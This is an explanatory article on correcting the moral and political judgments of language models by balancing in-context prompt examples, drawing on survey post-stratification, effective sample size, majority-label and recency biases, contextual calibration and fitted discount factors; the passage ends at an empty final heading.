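# Reweighting Prompt Examples to Correct Value-Laden Language Model Outputs

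## Survey weights and prompt examples

Reweighting prompt examples is a proposed way to correct the moral and political judgments of a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. If the prompt, the text that precedes the model's answer, includes other questions and people's answers to them, those answers can change how the model answers the next question. The proposal is to choose these examples so that the people who answered match a population, much as a pollster corrects a sample with too many city dwellers.

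Researchers want to correct model outputs because of evidence that models represent people unevenly. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations*, summarise research in which models gave homogeneous answers, diverged from real survey responses and fitted many demographic groups poorly. A value-laden output, meaning an answer that expresses a moral, political or cultural judgment, usually has no right answer to correct toward, so researchers use the spread of opinion in some population instead. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, build this substitution into their definition of bias, which is the gap between a model's predictions and an "ideal distribution" that the researcher has to specify for each application. They concede that people may disagree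 on moral grounds about what the ideal is. Survey statistics can help a model match a chosen population, but they can't determine which population to choose.

### How examples steer an answer

In-context learning means that a model adjusts its answers based on examples in the prompt, without changing its parameters, the numbers set during training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. They gave the model as many solved cases as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and then one unsolved case to complete.

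With moral questions, such a prompt might read: "Is it wrong to keep a wallet found in the street? Yes. Is it wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings? No. Is it wrong to stay home on election day? Yes. Is it wrong to read a partner's messages?" The model continues the text, and the pattern makes "Yes" and "No" the most likely next words. The probabilities it assigns to those two words are its answer. Replacing the first three answers with another person's may shift these probabilities, even though the model and the last question stay the same. Each question with its answer is called an example; papers also call it a demonstration, exemplar or shot.

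*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the compact formal version. The output ŷ is a draw from the distribution

p(ŷ | d₁, d₂, …, d_K, x)

where d₁ to d_K are the examples and x is the new question. The notation has no term for how much each example counts. Whatever influence an example has, it has through the model's internal processing, and nobody sets it directly.

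Examples also show the format of an answer while carrying information about whoever gave the answers, and the two effects are hard to separate. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) includes a prompt that lists the percentages of a named group that chose each option on a series of related questions, then asks for the group's percentages on a new question. The prompt describes the earlier questions both as a guide to formatting and as "insight into how this group would respond". Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns something new from its examples or recognises a pattern already familiar from training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several competing accounts of the process, including Bayesian inference, gradient descent and linear regression. This uncertainty is a problem for anyone who wants to correct a skewed judgment, because ten answers from rural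 voters might inform the model about rural opinion or might only cue a kind of text in which such answers are common.

*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval* cites research that ranks example selection as the most important influence on how well in-context learning works. That work selects examples to improve accuracy on tasks with correct answers. The proposal here instead targets the composition of the prompt, meaning the share of each answer and each group among the examples. If a model's judgments lean toward one part of a population, the remedy would be a set of examples whose composition matches the whole population.

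### Post-stratification

Pollsters have long had to deal with respondents who do not represent the population. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) retell the standard cautionary example in *balance*, a guide to Meta's weighting software. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* approached 10 million Americans about the presidential election, received about 2.4 million replies and forecast a decisive win for Alfred Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won 62% of the vote. The magazine had drawn its names from its own readers, telephone lists and club memberships, which left out many poorer voters. People who strongly disliked Roosevelt were also more likely to reply, so another million replies from the same lists would have repeated the error.

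Post-stratification repairs part of such damage after the answers are in. The analyst sorts respondents into strata, subgroups such as rural voters whose share of the population is known, averages the answers within each stratum, and recombines the averages according to the population shares:

estimate = Σ Pₛ ȳₛ

Here Pₛ is the share of stratum s in the population and ȳₛ is the mean answer of the respondents from that stratum. The same result comes from giving every respondent a weight,

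wₛ = Pₛ / Sₛ

where Sₛ is the stratum's share of the sample, and then taking the weighted mean of all the answers. A group at half its proper size in the sample gets a weight of 2. (Machine-learning papers often call a model's parameters its "weights". Here a weight is always how much one respondent, or one example, counts in the result.)

Suppose a survey of 100 people asks whether they approve of some policy. The population is half urban and half rural, but 80 of the respondents live in cities.

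| Stratum | Respondents | Sample share | Population share | Weight | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 80 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 70% (56 people) |
| Rural | 20 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 40% (8 people) |

The raw estimate is 64 approvals out of 100, or 64%. The post-stratified estimate is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%. Weighting each respondent gives the same figure. The 56 urban approvals, weighted at 0.625 each, total 35, and the 8 rural approvals, weighted at 2.5 each, total 20. The weights of all 100 respondents sum to 100, so the estimate is (35 + 20) / 100 = 55%.

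The correction has a price in precision, because half of the estimate now rests on 20 people. The usual measure of that price is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted respondents that would give the same precision as the weighted sample. The formula, which goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is the squared sum of the weights over the sum of the squared weights:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 10,000 / 156.25 = 64

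The effective sample size of 64 equals the raw approval figure only by coincidence. *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, the documentation of a statistical package, presents the same quantity using a design effect, which is one plus the squared relative spread of the weights. Here the design effect is 1.5625, and dividing the 100 respondents by it gives 64.

Sarig and colleagues point out that Kish's formula assumes weights and answers are unrelated. In the example they are related, because the heavily weighted rural respondents also approve less, so 64 is an approximation. A direct calculation from the two strata gives about 68. With either figure, weighting seems worthwhile, since it moves the estimate 9 points toward the correct value while raising the standard error from 4.8 to 6.0 percentage points.

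### What the estimator needs

Post-stratification needs population shares from outside the survey. Pew Research Center's *Weighting survey data with the pewmethods R package* takes them from official sources such as the American Community Survey, and its demonstration uses a table with 36 rows, one for each combination of sex, age group and education level.

Even official population shares depend on the source chosen. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million fictitious Korean profiles, made for use in prompts, with government statistics on sex, age group and province. The share of any subgroup built from those variables could differ by up to 1.81 percentage points from the resident register of April 2026, but by at most 0.56 points from the 2024 census of Korean nationals. The two sources have different dates,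 and the register includes citizens living abroad, whom the census figure excludes.

These discrepancies are small and involve well-counted traits. Moral and political judgments often divide along lines that official statistics do not record, such as party loyalty. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes how pollsters handle such cases. One study adjusted 2012 polls with party shares from 2008 exit polls, assuming that party identification changes slowly. Many of the strata one might want to balance in a prompt would require a similar assumption.

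The second requirement is at least one respondent in every stratum, because an empty stratum has no mean to weight. The number of strata grows quickly as characteristics are added. *Multilevel Calibration Weighting for Survey Data*, by Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman, shows this with a Pew poll of 2,062 people from October 2016. Fully crossing eight ordinary characteristics gave 12,347 combinations, and those with any respondents covered less than a quarter of the population.

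Raking is the common way around this. It matches several marginal totals instead of every combination of traits. The analyst adjusts the weights until the sexes are in proportion, then the age groups, then the education levels, and repeats the cycle until the weights stop changing. Combinations of traits can still be out of proportion, which biases estimates when opinion depends on a combination. Ben-Michael and colleagues link the errors of many state polls in 2016 to one such combination, white voters without a college education, particularly in the Midwest.

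The last requirement is the hardest to check. Selection is ignorable if, within each stratum, a person's chance of being included does not depend on the answer they would give. The 20 rural respondents represent rural people only if this condition holds. Suppose rural supporters of the policy were twice as likely to take part as rural opponents. A 40% approval rate among rural respondents would then mean 25% approval among all rural people, and if the urban figure is sound, true approval in the population would be 47.5%. The weighted estimate would still be 55%, and the data alone would not be enough to detect the error.

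Song and Hong likewise argue that matching the demographics of artificial respondents is necessary but not sufficient for valid answers. They cite a Korean simulation of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age group barely reduced the systematic error. Weighting removes only the part of a bias explained by the weighting variables.

### From respondents to examples

The correspondence between a survey and a prompt can now be set out item by item.

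| Survey | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Target population | The people whose judgments the output should reflect |
| Respondent and answer | Example: a question with one person's or one group's answer |
| Sample | The pool of available examples |
| Stratum | The group to which the person who gave the answer belongs |
| Weight | How many places a group gets in the prompt, relative to its numbers in the pool |
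| Deciding whether to respond | The steps by which an answer enters the pool and then the prompt |
| Weighted mean | The probabilities the model assigns to the answers to a new question |

A prompt has no field for an example's numeric weight. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, had the same problem with training data and solved it by duplicating labels. They simulated a population in which half the people, type A, are less likely to call a tweet offensive and the other half, type B, are more likely to. One of their datasets had six labels from type A and three from type B for every tweet. Dividing population share by sample share gives weights of 0.75 for type A and 1.5 for type B, and multiplying both by 4/3 turns them into 1 and 2, so they duplicated each type B label once.

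Eckman and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, on the repaired data. Its predicted probabilities that a tweet was offensive matched the true share of annotators who would say so about as closely as those of a classifier trained on a representative set. Classifiers trained on the unbalanced data did worse, and their errors grew as the two types diverged. All the classifiers were about equally accurate on the yes-or-no decision, so measuring only that accuracy would not have revealed the problem or the repair. The result for hate speech, a much rarer label, was weaker. The copies brought no improvement on the full set of tweets, though they appeared to help on ambiguous ones.

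PAIR is the nearest precedent in machine learning for reweighting prompt examples, but it has the advantage of working on training data. Training of this kind minimises a sum of errors over all the labels, so a duplicated label counts twice. Duplicating an example in a prompt adds text but doesn't necessarily double the example's influence.

With a prompt, it is more natural to pick a balanced set from the start. A 20-example prompt drawn from the survey above could hold ten urban answers, seven of them approving, and ten rural answers, four of them approving. That makes 11 approvals in 20, or 55%. This approach loses more precision than weighting does. The pool has only 20 rural answers, so the largest balanced prompt without repeats holds 40 examples and discards 60 urban ones, whereas weighting kept the equivalent of 64 respondents. Shah and colleagues recommend both resampling and post-stratification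 against selection bias, but they note this drawback of discarding data from the larger group.

The comparison is weakest in the last row of the table. A survey estimate concerns the question that the respondents answered. If every example in the prompt answered the question of interest, we could compute the weighted mean by hand and wouldn't need a model. The model is useful when the examples answer other questions, as in the prompt from *Speak vs. Know*, and it has to infer opinion on the new question from them. Survey weighting doesn't include this inference and offers no guarantee about it.

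*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) also takes population shares into account when the model answers. These shares, the Pₛ in the estimator, are data, but they carry no information about opinions, so the model has to estimate the ȳₛ. Nguyen and colleagues build many prompts instead of one, each containing a handful of real people's answers. Without using demographic information, they select a set in which every person in the population has at least one prompt that makes the model answer much as they would. Their criterion, the average distance from each person to the nearest prompt, rewards coverage but does not by itself give more prompts to views that more people hold.

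Another difference is that a survey's skew is in the sample, while a language model's may be in its prior, the answer probabilities it has before it sees any examples. Balancing the examples does not remove a skew in the prior. Suppose a hypothetical model starts at 90% approval, with a prior as firm as 20 examples, and combines this by simple averaging with a balanced prompt in which 11 of 20 examples approve. The result is (18 + 11) / 40, or 72.5%, well above the 55% in the examples. To bring the output down to 55%, the prompt would need only 4 approvals in 20, which would misrepresent both urban and rural people. In such a case, the examples can be chosen to match the population or to correct the output, but not both.

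### Counting and order

Apart from the prior, the comparison rests on two requirements that a survey estimator meets by construction and a model may not.

In a weighted survey, each case counts according to its weight. In the worked survey, one rural respondent who changes from disapproval to approval raises the estimate by 2.5 percentage points, and one urban respondent raises it by 0.625. In the balanced prompt of 20, one changed answer should count for 5 points, but nothing in a model's design ensures this. A model with majority label bias, a tendency to give the most frequent answer among the examples, could approve nearly every time when 11 of the 20 examples are approvals. Shah and colleagues describe a related failure, overamplification, in which trained models exaggerate the proportions in their data. In one collection of captioned images, 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen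 mentioned a woman, and standard models trained on it predicted a woman 63% of the time.

The other requirement is that order does not matter. A sum over respondents is the same in any order, but a prompt is a sequence, and a model with recency bias favours the answer that appears near its end. Statisticians call data exchangeable if every ordering has the same probability. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a necessary condition for exchangeable predictions, which is that letting a model fill in missing cases from its own predictions should not, on average, change what it predicts next. In tests on synthetic data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all models from before 2025, violated the condition in some settings. The researchers warned against relying on such models where order should be irrelevant.

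Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that shuffling the same examples changes a model's probabilities, and ask how much this reduces predictive accuracy. They prove that the expected loss from using one arbitrary order equals the loss from averaging predictions over orders, plus a term that is never negative. Averaging therefore never increases the expected loss, and reduces it whenever different orders give different predictions. In tests on two Qwen2.5 models with 256 examples of a random binary symbol, lightly smoothed predictions came within 0.02 bits of the ideal Bayesian ones.

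That is encouraging for the survey comparison, within limits. A string of zeros and ones has no moral content and gives the model little basis for a strong prior, and few prompts of survey answers contain as many as 256 examples. Chlon and colleagues also found that the models' predictions were closer to those of a Bayesian, who starts with a prior, than to the plain frequency of the symbols so far, which is what post-stratification uses, with weights added. The difference was largest when there were few examples.

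A model may treat moral examples as a weighted sample, and experiments can test this hypothesis in parts. An experiment can change the number of approvals while keeping the order fixed, shuffle the order while keeping the composition fixed, or alter a group's share and check whether the answer moves by the amount the weights predict.

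## How label counts and order moved GPT-3's answers

Early evidence on both requirements comes from *Calibrate Before Use*, in which Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few sentences from film reviews, each labelled Positive or Negative, and had it label a new one. Each sentence has a correct label, so unwanted influence from the examples shows up as lower accuracy.

### Three biases in GPT-3

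Zhao and colleagues ran their most thorough test on a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the full model. They drew ten sets of four examples and ran each set in all 24 possible orders. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. With just two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when a negative remark about a Disney sequel came before a positive one about an independent film, and 51.3% in the reverse order.

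The researchers then counted how often the model answered Positive on test sentences that were half positive and half negative. GPT-3 favored whichever label was more common among the examples (majority label bias) and, when the labels were evenly split, the label that filled the final places (recency bias). Recency could outweigh the majority. After three positive examples followed by one negative, nearly 90% of the predictions were negative. Weighting the four examples equally in a survey estimate would put Negative at 25%, and reaching 90% would require giving the last example 27 times the weight of each of the others. That figure exaggerates the change in the underlying probabilities, because a slight tilt toward Negative can flip many predictions.

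In a test of factual recall, GPT-3 had to complete statements such as "Obama was born in" after seeing four completed ones. It repeated one of the four earlier answers in 50.2% of cases, although a repeat was correct in only 24.7%. All four examples influenced its answers, and the later ones had more influence. The model overused the first two answers by about 8 percentage points each, the third by 14.3 and the fourth by 16.1.

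Common token bias is a model's tendency to output words that are frequent in its training text. On a set of encyclopedia entries with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". This bias is part of the model's prior, and on moral questions it could make the model favor the word "Yes" regardless of what is asked.

The full model's results varied less on film reviews. With four examples, it averaged 93.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points across random sets of examples, while the small version averaged 59.1%, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points. On news topics, however, the full model's standard deviation was still 10.9 points.

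### An explanation from attention

Language models of this kind rely on attention, a calculation that sets how much each earlier word contributes to processing the current one. A model runs many of these calculations in parallel, each called a head. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, looked for the heads that matter most in two older models, Llama-7B and GPT-J. They replaced meaningful labels with "foo" and "bar", so the models had to learn the labels from the prompt. Disabling 12 heads, about 1% of the total, cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%.

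They propose that these heads compare the new sentence with each example and copy the labels of the examples that match best. The attention that example j receives is

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

where sⱼ is the match score between the example and the new sentence, and the sum here covers only the examples' labels. The pull toward a label is the total attention on all the examples that carry it. If every score were equal, this total would be the label's plain share of the examples, or 11/20 for approval in the balanced prompt described earlier. Majority label bias follows directly, since a label with more examples collects more attention. Recency bias arises because a word's position also enters the score, and later positions score higher.

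If this account is right, each example's weight depends on its similarity to the new question and its place in the prompt, not on population shares. Yu and Ananiadou tested the account by intervening in the attention heads. Boosting the attention on the rarer label reduced the accuracy changes caused by imbalance by 22% on average, and removing position information reduced the variation across orders by 17%. They attribute part of the remaining order effect to earlier layers of the model.

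Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a more elaborate mechanism in three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety heads read the labels, and they favour late examples by 0.5 to 0.85 nats, a logarithmic unit. That would give the last example roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times the attention of the first, and a fitted discount factor could describe this slope. About two dozen other heads push the model away from the most recent label, and when the researchers disabled them, the model leaned toward whichever label came last.

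The two groups of heads cancel out only on average. Shuffling the examples left the mean result unchanged, but on half of the prompts it moved the answer by more than one nat, enough to take a 50% probability to 73%. Gao and Gao also found that a head's total attention to the examples that match the new sentence is nearly fixed. For one head, the total was 0.18 of its attention with six matching examples and 0.19 with nine. Adding examples mostly split the same amount of attention among more of them, which is a further reason to doubt that duplicating an example doubles its influence.

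### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the three biases usually combine into a simple shift of all the model's probabilities in one direction. For one film-review prompt, raising the threshold for a Positive answer from 50% to 68% would have brought accuracy to 94%. Their method, contextual calibration, estimates the shift without any further labelled data:

1. Keep the examples in the prompt, but replace the new sentence with a content-free input such as "N/A".
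2. Record the probability of each label. In their illustration, GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for Negative.
3. For each real sentence, divide the probability of each label by the recorded one, and choose the label with the larger result.

As a formula, with the results rescaled to sum to one,

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | examples, x) / p(y | examples, "N/A")

Suppose the model gives a real sentence a 60% probability of Positive. Dividing gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for Positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for Negative, so the answer changes to Negative, with a rescaled probability of 52%.

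With eight examples, calibration raised the small model's accuracy on film reviews from 54.0% to 82.0%. With four examples, it raised the full model's accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. Calibration changed little where the full model was already accurate. The choice of content-free input also affected accuracy. In one test, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the input was "the", and 79.4% when it was "the man.", so the main experiments averaged three inputs.

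Later variants change how the baseline is measured. Batch calibration, which *TriCalRAG* (2026) describes, replaces "N/A" with the model's average prediction over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews domain-context calibration, which targets bias from a task's subject matter, and adds a method for labels of several words. The original method calibrates only the first piece of a label, which is a serious limitation for survey answers because "not very important" and "not at all important" begin with the same word.

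### Calibration can undo the reweighting

In review classification, majority label bias is an error because the mix of labels in the prompt carries no information about the next review. But reweighting relies on the same effect. If replacing urban answers with rural ones didn't change the output, balancing the prompt would achieve nothing. Contextual calibration measures its baseline with the examples still in the prompt, so it removes the general influence of their labels, including any influence the researcher intended.

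A hypothetical model gives "approve" a probability of 80% on a content-free question with no examples, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the balanced prompt, with 11 approvals and 9 disapprovals, multiplies those odds by 11/9, the probability rises to 83%. The raw answer to a new question that favors neither answer is also 83%. Contextual calibration divides the raw odds by the odds at the 83% baseline, measured with the examples, and gives 50%. Dividing by the odds at the 80% baseline, measured without examples, gives odds of 11 to 9, or 55%, the same figure that post-stratification produced.

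Zhao and colleagues stress that the bias changes with the format and the examples, so the baseline without examples may not show the bias that operates in a full prompt. A closer baseline would use 20 examples in the same format, ten approving and ten disapproving. Dividing by that baseline would preserve the effect of the one extra approval.

The labels' influence on the output may not always be worth keeping, though. Examples usually answer other questions, and a "Yes" to "Is it wrong to keep a wallet found in the street?" is little evidence of whether people approve of a tax. Majority label bias still pushes the model toward "Yes" on the tax question when most of the examples have that answer. A researcher can separate the word from the opinion by rewording half of the questions so that the same views produce equal numbers of "Yes" and "No". If the output still changes when rural answers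 replace urban ones in the same positions, the content of the answers is the more likely cause. Calibration is less likely to remove this effect, because the opinions in the examples have little bearing on a content-free input.

There is some evidence that a prompt's composition can counter a bias the model already has. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on data that paired one label with short texts and the other with long ones, so the model learned to use length as a cue. A prompt with 16 examples showing the opposite pattern countered the learned bias. That prompt was deliberately skewed, like the hypothetical one with 4 approvals in 20.

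In the same experiments, models picked up length as a cue from about eight examples, even when average lengths differed by only a few words, and the effect usually grew with more examples. Even a balanced prompt, with the right number of rural answers, could therefore skew a model's answers if the questions answered "No" happened to be longer.

### Rotating the examples

A researcher can try to correct for order by rotating the examples, which leaves the label counts unchanged. With three approvals and one disapproval, this takes four prompts. The researcher moves the last example to the front for each new prompt, so that every example appears once in each position, and then averages the four answers.

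Rotation removes the advantage of a late position but does not correct a model's tendency to exaggerate or ignore label counts. A model that simply repeated the last answer would approve in three of the four prompts, matching the 75% approval among the examples. But if a model always gave the majority answer, it would approve in all four, and the average would be 100%.

Rotation also controls for each example's position, but not for which examples are next to it. Twenty examples have only 20 rotations but more than two quintillion possible orders. Gao and Gao's shuffling results suggest that the extra prompts matter most when the researcher needs the answer to a single question, because the effects of order had already averaged out across many prompts.

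### A baseline for opinions

Calibrating to a uniform answer assumes that every option would be equally likely if the question had no content, though the answers to real questions can still be uneven. The assumption is reasonable for film reviews when half are positive, but people answering a survey may favour some options in general.

Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), dealt with this problem when comparing Google's 2022 model PaLM with the World Values Survey, an international poll. Whatever the question, PaLM leaned toward options such as "very important" and in some cases gave almost no probability to options containing "rather". Johnson measured the probability PaLM gave each option without a survey question, divided the option's probability with the question by that figure, and rescaled the results. On the importance of religion, the correction roughly halved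 PaLM's probability for "very important".

Whether Johnson's justification holds depends on the purpose of the measurement. The preference should be removed when studying how a model's answers vary with the question, but not when studying what the model outputs. Correcting a skewed answer is difficult because human respondents also choose "very important" often. On the importance of family, 92% of Australians chose it and PaLM gave it 84%, so lowering PaLM's figure would have widened the gap.

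A baseline taken from people could solve this. One passage of the thesis describes replacing the model's preference with the corresponding human one from the survey, although a later passage describes only the division. With the replacement, the adjusted answer would be

q(y) ∝ p(y | question) × h(y) / m(y)

where m(y) is the model's general preference for option y and h(y) is the human one. If h comes from people's answers to many other questions, it is a sensible estimate of how often they choose each option. If it comes from the question under study, the correction supplies the very answer that the model was supposed to estimate.

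Johnson also reports that removing an answer option can change the balance among the others, which is a problem for any method that divides by fixed numbers. In the thesis's example, removing "not at all important" from the family question lowers "very important" from 84% to 75% and raises "not very important" from 7% to 15%, even though the removed option had very little probability. A baseline is therefore valid only for the set of options used to measure it.

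Batch calibration, by contrast, assumes that opinion is evenly divided on average across the questions in the batch. If most people condemn most of the acts described in those questions, the method would erase real agreement. A researcher could instead use questions with known survey results and adjust the model's answers until their average matched the population's. Like raking, this fits a known total, but it corrects the output directly and does not need balanced examples.

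Reframing the question can also help to decide what a baseline should remove. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) calls a bias shallow if it disappears when the question is framed differently, and deep if it persists. Asked directly for a random number, a model answered 42, but this preference was shallow and disappeared under other framings. Its preference for the monarch when asked for a random popular butterfly was deep. Optimising the prompt reduced shallow bias by 5.8 percentage points and deep bias by only 1.6. A lean toward "Yes" that disappears when the question is reworded is safe to treat as an artefact, but one that persists may be the moral or political skew that reweighting is meant to correct. The figures suggest that changing the prompt does less to reduce this kind of skew.

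### The same biases in newer models

Majority label bias remains strong in small models. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, using eight examples that each described a dog or a cat. With balanced labels, the models correctly labelled 51% to 86% of new dog descriptions. When all eight examples had the label "cat", no model correctly labelled more than 12%. Qwen3-8B correctly labelled 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and 0% when all eight were. This drop resembles the problem of an empty stratum in post-stratification, because an answer that no example gives can disappear from the output. Contextual and batch calibration left a gap of 40 percentage points.

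Even a single example can have a similar effect. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) reports that one example made the predictions of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, collapse to one label on a test of logical inference. A milder version appeared in GPT-3 in 2021, when its accuracy on encyclopedia topics fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

Long prompts do not reliably solve the problem. In *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models as many past cases as their computing budget allowed, 512 in one task. Across 50 benchmarks, the added cases lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 69.9% to 65.0%, but raised that of the larger Qwen3.5-27B from 74.0% to 78.8%. On five tasks with unbalanced labels, a separate statistical predictor that used the same cases beat prompting by 14.5 points in balanced accuracy, which weights each label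 equally and so penalises favouring the common one. The researchers are promoting that predictor, and its advantage may have causes besides majority label bias.

Order now seems to affect accuracy much less than it did in GPT-3's worst cases. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models on classification, mathematics and other tasks, with ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The average standard deviation in accuracy across orders was 2.0 percentage points, nearly as much as the 2.3 points from changing the examples. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, was more sensitive to order than to the choice of examples, at 2.3 against 2.0 points. These figures may understate the problem for opinion research, because accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, whereas an estimate of opinion moves with every change in probability.

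More examples can reduce the effect of order, depending on the task. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five random orders of the same examples and found little variation with long prompts on tasks without reasoning. On tasks whose examples included written reasoning, the variation grew with more examples. A longer prompt might therefore be less stable if its examples gave people's reasons along with their moral verdicts.

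Examples can also make a model prefer a particular position among the answer options. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions from A to D and recorded the gap between the best and worst accuracy. They then added five examples, whose correct answers may not have been spread evenly across the four letters.

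| Model | Gap without examples (points) | Gap with five examples (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

The examples widened the gap in the first three models and slightly narrowed it in the two strongest. The narrowing may not extend to opinion questions, though, because they may lack a correct answer that a strong model can give regardless of a pattern of letters.

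Even recent models show a related bias on moral questions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the bias caused by the words "yes" and "no" from the bias caused by their position. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning, the total bias was 0.736 on the study's scale, of which 0.404 came from the words and the rest from their position. Claude Opus 5 had a total bias of 0.318 without extended reasoning and 0.040 with reasoning at the maximum setting.

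## How much each example counts

The order of the examples and the number with each label both affect a model's answers, but accuracy scores don't show how much weight each example has. That weight is easier to measure when the examples are coin flips, because probability theory gives the correct prediction after any sequence of flips. Researchers can compare the correct prediction with the model's at every step and work out how much each flip contributed.

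Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open models from 2023 and 2024 on coin flips. They gave each model a sentence that listed a series of flips and stopped before the next result, then recorded the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads on average across 50 wordings, a lean that is part of the model's prior. Three flips brought the predictions much closer to the coin's true bias, though a gap remained even after 100. Larger models did not do better, and in one family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest was mostly less accurate than the smaller ones.

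### A discount on older flips

To follow the updating step by step, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads was 75% for the first 50 flips and 25% for the rest. A standard Bayesian predictor keeps two counts, h for heads and t for tails, which start at values set by its prior. Each flip adds one to the matching count, and the predicted chance of heads is h / (h + t).

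This rule matched the general shape of the models' predictions but not their details. The fit improved, and was almost perfect in some cases, when the researchers shrank both counts by a discount factor γ before adding each new flip:

h ← γh + 1 if the flip is heads, and γh otherwise

t ← γt + 1 if the flip is tails, and γt otherwise

With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. With a lower γ, older flips lose influence as new ones arrive. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruct version, which was further trained to follow instructions. For Mistral 7B, γ was higher in the instruct version (0.91) than in the base version (0.69).

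The rule implies a weight for every flip. The last flip enters at full value, the one before it has shrunk once, and an example i places from the end has shrunk i times, so its weight is γⁱ. Suppose a prompt has ten examples, five with one answer followed by five with the other. Ignoring the prior, the later answer's share of the total weight is

1 / (1 + γ⁵)

which is 65% at 0.88 and 98% at 0.47, although each answer makes up half the prompt. In a long prompt, Kish's formula for the effective sample size reduces to

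(1 + γ) / (1 − γ)

That is about 16 examples for a factor of 0.88 and 2.7 for a factor of 0.47, no matter how many the prompt contains. The table shows the results of both formulas for the eight fitted factors.

| Model | Fitted γ | Weight of the last five of ten examples | Effective sample size of a long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.33 | over 99% | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 97% | 2.9 |
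| Gemma 2 2B, instruct | 0.31 | over 99% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 65% | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.47 | 98% | 2.7 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 66% | 15.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 86% | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 0.91 | 61% | 21.4 |

A small effective sample size may explain why a gap remained after 100 flips. An estimate based on only the last 16 flips has the random error of a 16-flip sample, however long the prompt is.

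### The discount applied to a balanced prompt

These experiments used coin flips and did not measure the weight of survey answers, so applying the discount factors to opinions is only an illustration. It shows how much could go wrong in a prompt with the right mix of examples.

In the balanced prompt from the survey example, seven of the ten urban answers and four of the ten rural ones approve, so the correct estimate is 55%. At a discount factor of 0.88, the last of the 20 examples has 13% of the weight and the first has about 1%, when each should have 5%. If all the urban answers come first and approvals are spread evenly within each group, the estimate is about 47%. If the rural answers come first, it is about 63%. At a discount factor of 0.47, the last answer has more than half the weight.

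Alternating urban and rural answers removes most of the distortion at 0.88, where the group placed second in each pair gets 53% of the weight. At 0.47, that group still gets 68%. Rotating the examples works better because, under this rule, averaging over all the rotations gives every example equal weight.

Duplicating an example, as Eckman and colleagues did with training labels, would be less reliable. Two adjacent copies have 1 + γ times the weight of a single one, which is 1.88 at the milder discount and 1.47 at the stronger one. The extra copy also pushes all earlier examples back one place, which reduces their weight. A copy at the start of a 20-example prompt would add almost no weight.

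One advantage of discounting is that it also weakens the prior. In the earlier hypothetical case, a prior of 90% approval, with the weight of 20 examples, led to an estimate of 72.5% from a balanced prompt. At a discount factor of 0.88, the prior would retain only 8% of its original weight after 20 examples. If approvals were evenly spread through the prompt, the estimate would be about 61%, much closer to 55%.

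### How far to trust the discount factors

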